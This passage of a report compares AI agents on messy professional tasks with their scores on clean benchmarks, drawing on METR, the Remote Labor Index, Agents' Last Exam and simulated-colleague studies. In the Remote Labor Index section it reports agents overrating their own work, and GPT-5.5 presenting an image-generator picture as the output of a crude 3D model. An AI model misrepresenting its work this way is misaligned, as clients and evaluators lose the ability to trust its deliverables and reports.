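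Giving in usually lowered the joint total only slightly, since the deals that models accepted under pressure still averaged 95% of the best total. People did no better in the real negotiations behind 13 of these tasks. Only one of the 13 pairs found the best deal, although each person was bargaining for their own points. The checking view explains little here, because the models could calculate the value of each split. They gave up the better deal after identifying it, and more reasoning made them give in more often.

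Failures of initiative mostly had a different cause. In one task, a supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, and an absent colleague has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times and protected only its own orders. In a hospital task, however, Opus found a patient with a latex allergy in the wrong place on a colleague's surgery list, while Astra never opened the list.

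In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures to take the initiative. Being busy made models less likely to take it. Three of the six did so in 92% of runs on quiet days and 72% on days when they had their own work and routine items kept arriving.

Wu and colleagues built 94 of the tasks from real-world records, such as aviation accident reports and clinical cases, and adapted the other 146 from existing benchmarks and datasets. The adapted tasks were harder by 10.4 points on average (95% interval 6.2 to 14.4), which is surprising if you expect real work to be harder for AI than tests. The models ranked almost identically on the two kinds of task, with a correlation of 0.99.

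A task isn't hard for AI just because it comes from a real event. But a task based on an accident report is less messy than the accident itself, because investigators have already established what mattered and the researchers have turned their findings into a short conversation with a checkable outcome. Both kinds of task also used the same sort of scripted teammate and the same scoring, which may partly explain why the rankings agree so closely. The result is evidence against the idea that benchmark material is always easier, but it can't show how models would have done during the accident.

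### Whether simulated colleagues are too easy

Language models may be more patient and consistent than the people they simulate. To test this, Zhou and colleagues reran τ-bench's 165 tasks with 451 people in place of the simulated customer, keeping the agent and the scoring the same. They then compared the people with 31 language models in the same role.

The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people pushed back. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this creates an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

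The effect on scores depended on which model played the customer. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with simulated and human customers in each group. The average difference was about 17 percentage points with GPT-5.1 as the customer and 10 with GPT-4o. Separate groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points, so the best simulations differed from people only slightly more than that. The human customers were paid to play a role, though, and a traveller who has really missed a flight would probably be less patient.

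*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) compared real and simulated workers in a single, more open-ended project. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol managed two people in Cairo over chat for five shifts of three to four hours. Its goal was to build as many USB desk lamps as possible with 7,000 Egyptian pounds, and it built two.

One worker made about 0.45 mistakes an hour and the other about 0.76, such as misreading an instruction or changing route without saying so. They made roughly 23 mistakes in total over 19 hours each. Shops caused more setbacks than the workers did, and the model's own decisions did more damage than either. It bought only one of a shop's five lamp stands and never managed to get more. It also sent parts to a technician 75 minutes away, although a technician next door to the parts shop had wired the first lamp.

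Ahmed and Khalil then built a simulation of the first two shifts, with a language model playing the workers, the shops and the city. An early version was too easy. An agent taped light strips inside cardboard tubes without ever testing the design, and every lamp worked. When the language model chose the workers' mistakes, all nine were late reports or short detours. The researchers had to use a separate program to impose more serious mistakes at random, at about the rates they had counted in Cairo.

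In the corrected simulation, GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of one lamp per trial and Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2. With a page of advice like one a previous manager might leave, Sol delivered 9.2 and Opus delivered 4.6. The advice covered where to buy parts, who could wire them and what had gone wrong before, so missing context explains much of what looked like poor management. The researchers based the advice on Sol's mistakes, which may be why it helped Sol more.

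If ORGWorld's colleagues are as accommodating as the workers in that early version, Fable 5.2 would solve fewer than 69.6% of the days in a company staffed by people. But real colleagues can also make up for an agent's failures. On the last afternoon in Cairo, the model stopped responding because its provider had run out of capacity, and it had not told the workers when to leave for the client's address. At 16:25, with the deadline at 17:00, a worker suggested leaving anyway.

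## Is performance on messy work keeping pace with clean tests?

Most of the simulated workplaces date from late 2026, so their results show how well agents handle messy work now, but not how fast they are improving. The barrier view and the fixed-penalty view differ mainly about that rate, and measuring it requires testing models released at different times on the same messy tasks. ORGWorld has only one round of scores so far. Epoch AI found in two rounds, the later one by Hong, that no model met its standard for an employee, but those rounds were only a month apart. A few other results cover a longer period.

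### Equal gains on METR's messier and cleaner tasks

Kwa and colleagues split METR's tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half and compared how successive models did on each. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both halves. They found no sign that progress was levelling off on the messier tasks.

This is evidence against the strongest form of the barrier view, on which performance on messy work stalls while performance on clean tests keeps improving. It is consistent with the 30% ceiling Witkin cites, because that ceiling covers tasks of every length, and messier tasks tend to be longer.

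But equal gains in percentage points do not prove that the two time horizons grew equally fast. On METR's success curve, a longer horizon multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p). A gain of 40 points can correspond to a large or a small change in the odds, depending on where it starts. Rearranging the formula for the curve gives

h₂/h₁ = (odds₂/odds₁)^(1/b)

where h₁ and h₂ are the horizons at the start and end. The table applies this to 28 months of progress on tasks of a single length, with b at 1.06 and illustrative starting points:

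| Success rises from | to | Odds multiply by | Horizon multiplies by | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 15.5 | 13 | 7.5 months |
| 10% | 50% | 9 | 8 | 9.4 months |
| 30% | 70% | 5.4 | 5 | 12 months |
| 55% | 95% | 15.5 | 13 | 7.5 months |

If success rose from 30% to 70% on the messier tasks and from 55% to 95% on the cleaner ones, the gap between the two horizons would have grown 2.7-fold, as the barrier view predicts. If it rose from 5% to 45% on the messier tasks and from 30% to 70% on the cleaner ones, messy work would have been catching up. METR's finding therefore rules out a stall on the messier tasks, but the two growth rates could still differ moderately in either direction.

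Even the messier half of METR's tasks was fairly clean. The average messiness score across all the tasks was 3.2 out of 16, so a task with only four messy features probably counted as one of the messier ones. Such a task might limit the number of guesses, be hard to restart, involve an unusual constraint and give the agent no easy way to check its answer, but still have a clear goal. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

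Other handicaps have behaved much as the fixed-penalty view predicts. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the horizons in the 2025 paper four to six times shorter, but they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days instead of 207. METR later found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, although the horizons were very different. These results show that a large constant penalty is possible, but they come from tests with clear goals, so they don't show that messiness imposes one.

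### METR's harder tasks of November 2026

By late 2026, METR's old tasks were too easy for the best models. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers abilities that matter for AI research and development, which they describe in the title as "getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America.

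Growth in the length of tasks AI can finish has not slowed for work with a checkable result. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. At METR's latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 28 hours by September 2026, so a working week is slightly ahead of the trend.

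In January, however, METR (2026) cautioned that different reasonable ways of extending its task collection could produce quite different trends, because nobody has defined precisely what range of work the tasks represent. When METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 that month and measured 14 models again, most of the new horizons still fell within the old margins of error. But those additions were more of the same kind of task, whereas the November ones include work that a program can't easily score.

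In one open-ended task, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

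These results fit the checking view well. A model can run the code for an evaluation it has designed and confirm that it works, but it can't quickly find out whether METR's researchers would learn anything from the evaluation. A philosophical argument has no code to run. The instructions can be clear in both cases, so vagueness alone would not explain the failures.

Both results also support the barrier view's claim that clean tests overstate what models can do, but neither shows how fast models are improving. When every attempt fails, even a large improvement can go unnoticed. Suppose an older model produced a useful evaluation design once in 1,000 attempts and a newer one once in 50. If each model produced 20 designs, probably none would be useful, because even the newer model would fail all 20 times in about two trials out of three. The trial would then miss that the newer model is 20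 times as likely to succeed. METR will learn more about the trend when some models start to produce useful designs, or if it scores the designs on a finer scale.

Epoch AI found a similar divide when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models using automatic checks. WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning problems, showed no acceleration in a setup without external tools, but only about a year of its data predates reasoning models, which limits the comparison. Epoch AI cautions that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. If so, the recent fall in METR's doubling time would have widened the gap between clean tests and messy work, even if performance on messy work is still improving at its old rate.

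### Research tasks that people hand to agents

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. Agents now complete 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On a success curve with b of 1.06, that implies a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of about two and a half hours. The horizon on METR's tasks is a 40-hour working week, which is roughly 16 times as long. That gap equals about 14 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time.

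Naam found a gap twice as large, 33-fold, when comparing the same models at 80% success. One reason could be that some tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, an objection Naam addresses. Researchers sometimes ask for an experiment that can't work or a bug fix that depends on missing data, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An agent that completes 46% of all tasks lasting about three hours would then reach 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes if no tasks were impossible. Naam's central estimate of the 80% horizon for OpenAI is 12 minutes.

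The 15% is only an assumption, and these tasks might be possible for a person but not for an agent. Some might depend on a conversation the agent never saw. That would support the barrier view, because better models would keep failing at them. To help show which explanation is right, one sample of the failed tasks could go to researchers who are new to them and another to colleagues who have worked on them before.

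Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. A change in what researchers delegate could explain this. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder jobs of the same length, such as planning an experiment instead of repairing a script, so success at that length can stay flat while the agents get better. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same set of tasks. A constant share of impossible tasks can't explain the slower growth, because the 80% horizon would still grow at the same rate as the agents' ability on the remaining tasks.

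AI with a short in-house horizon can also bring large benefits, because a researcher can start many attempts and keep those that work. In a heavily redacted study published in early November, METR claimed, according to Newsroom America, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

### The Remote Labor Index: from 6 projects to 38

The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence about growth because it has used the same freelance projects since October 2025. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The automation rate is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

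When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects, which Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* described as near the floor. By July 2026 the rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety. In whole projects, its figures work out as follows:

| Agent | Projects at professional standard, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
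| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The Decoder and Import AI (2026) give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference too small to matter here.

The odds of success on freelance work rose about sevenfold in nine months, although the success rate rose by 13 points, more slowly than scores in mathematics. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the odds of success on a clean task of fixed length would rise about sixfold over the same period. By this comparison, performance on freelance work has kept pace, as the fixed-penalty view predicts. Because there were only six successes at the start, the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from threefold to 18-fold.

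The testing setup also improved, so not all of the gain came from the models. For the three newest models, the Center for AI Safety used stronger agent programs, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. It allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Because the working agents tended to overrate their own work, it also added a second agent to review that work as a demanding client would and send it back for revision. This improved the results, which suggests that some of the earlier failures came from poor checking.

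Even so, the second agent doesn't check as well as a person would. The Center for AI Safety also built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match the overall human acceptance rate of 3.3% on four older models. People accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's work and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's, while the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. A graph based on the judge would have shown acceptance growing more than fivefold, when human acceptance had roughly doubled.

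In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator. The 3D model that was supposed to produce it was crude and misshapen, which a judge can notice only by opening it in the right program and looking around. The result gives the barrier view some support, because it shows how automatic scoring can exaggerate both the current level of performance and the progress made. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it is useful for deciding which one is better.

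The index is also a problem for the fixed-penalty view, which assumes that AI does worse on longer tasks. On these projects, AI success was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had taken. Current models can fail to transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly, yet they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon therefore doesn't describe performance on this work, so there is no horizon that messiness could shorten by a fixed factor. A looser version of the view could still be true, with success on messy work rising after a delay, but researchers would have to measure the delay directly instead of calculating it from METR's curve.

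Freelance projects are messy in only some respects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. The client has already written a brief and collected the files. The remaining difficulty is mainly in meeting an unstated standard of professional quality, along with the technical challenge of working with images, sound and three-dimensional models. The index is a much weaker measure of agents' progress at finding missing facts or dealing with colleagues.

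### Agents' Last Exam: pass rates and partial credit

Scores on Agents' Last Exam seem to have risen much faster. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* describes 1,490 professional tasks that a team led by Dawn Song at Berkeley built with more than 250 industry experts. The tasks cover 55 fields, and some require specialist programs for engineering, medical imaging or visual effects. At launch in June 2026, the best combination was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex agent program, which passed 26.2% of the tasks. The score reported for GPT-6 Astra in September was 59.3%, and by mid-November the top score in LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* was 75.8.

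These numbers do not form a single series. The 75.8 is an average rubric score, which gives credit for meeting some of a task's requirements, and it comes from 122 tasks in version 1.1 of the test. The 26.2% is a pass rate. The two measures can differ widely. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives both from a June leaderboard, where GPT-5.5 in Codex had a pass rate of 24.0% and a mean score of 42.8%. The same model had the best mean score, 45.8%, in another agent program.

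The table compares the possible readings with the growth in odds that METR's 3.6-month doubling time would produce on a clean task of fixed length:

| Comparison | Period | Change in score | Odds multiply by | Clean task at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 9 months | 2.5% to 15.8% | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Agents' Last Exam, if 59.3% is a pass rate | 3 months | 26.2% to 59.3% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
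| Agents' Last Exam, if 59.3% is a mean score | 3 months | 45.8% to 59.3% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam, mean scores on different versions | 5 months | 45.8% to 75.8% | 3.7 | 2.8 |

If GPT-6 Astra's score gives partial credit, as the later scores do, performance on professional work improved at about the same rate as on METR's clean tasks. If it is a pass rate, performance on professional work improved much faster. A mean score isn't a probability of success, so odds calculated from it are only a rough guide. LLM Reference warns that scores from the test's standard mode and code mode are not directly comparable. None of the readings suggests that performance on professional work is falling behind, which favours the fixed-penalty view over the barrier view, but the period is short and the tasks may have changed.

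Results on the two tests differ less when they come from the same model at about the same time. Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks on the June leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, and its work met the professional standard on 15.8% of Remote Labor Index projects in July. Much of the apparent contrast comes from comparing that July result with newer models' scores from September and November, some of which include partial credit.

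The Remote Labor Index's very low starting score accounts for some of the rest. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises a success rate of 2.5% to only 9%, but a rate of 26% to 58%.

The tests also reward different things. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on the June leaderboard, but on the Remote Labor Index it completed 15 projects and Fable 5 completed 38. Fable 5 had a larger budget on the index, and the agent programs differed, so the models' abilities may not explain the whole reversal. But a written rubric lists what the graders will look for, whereas a client comparing two engagement rings can reject one because its prongs look careless, a flaw the Center for AI Safety observed in Fable 5's design. A model can improve faster at meeting listed requirements than at satisfying a client.

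Progress on Agents' Last Exam has also been uneven across fields. Clauday reports scores above 60% in computational mathematics and agriculture, and below 30% in visual media and education. On the hardest tasks, the average across all models and agent programs was 2.6% at launch. The mathematics result fits the checking view. So does the low education score if graders look for good teaching, which an agent can't test without a student. The agriculture result is harder to classify without knowing how easily the agents could check their work on those tasks.

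### Workers' judgements of ordinary tasks

A broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found little evidence that AI improves in sudden jumps, mastering one narrow group of tasks at a time. Capabilities mostly improved continuously and across many kinds of work at once. The study used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations.

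This favours the fixed-penalty view, because people judged the work and the gains extended beyond fields with automatic checks. However, Mertens and colleagues included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt. Writing a reply to a customer's complaint could qualify, but finding out from three departments why the customer had been charged twice would be much harder to include.
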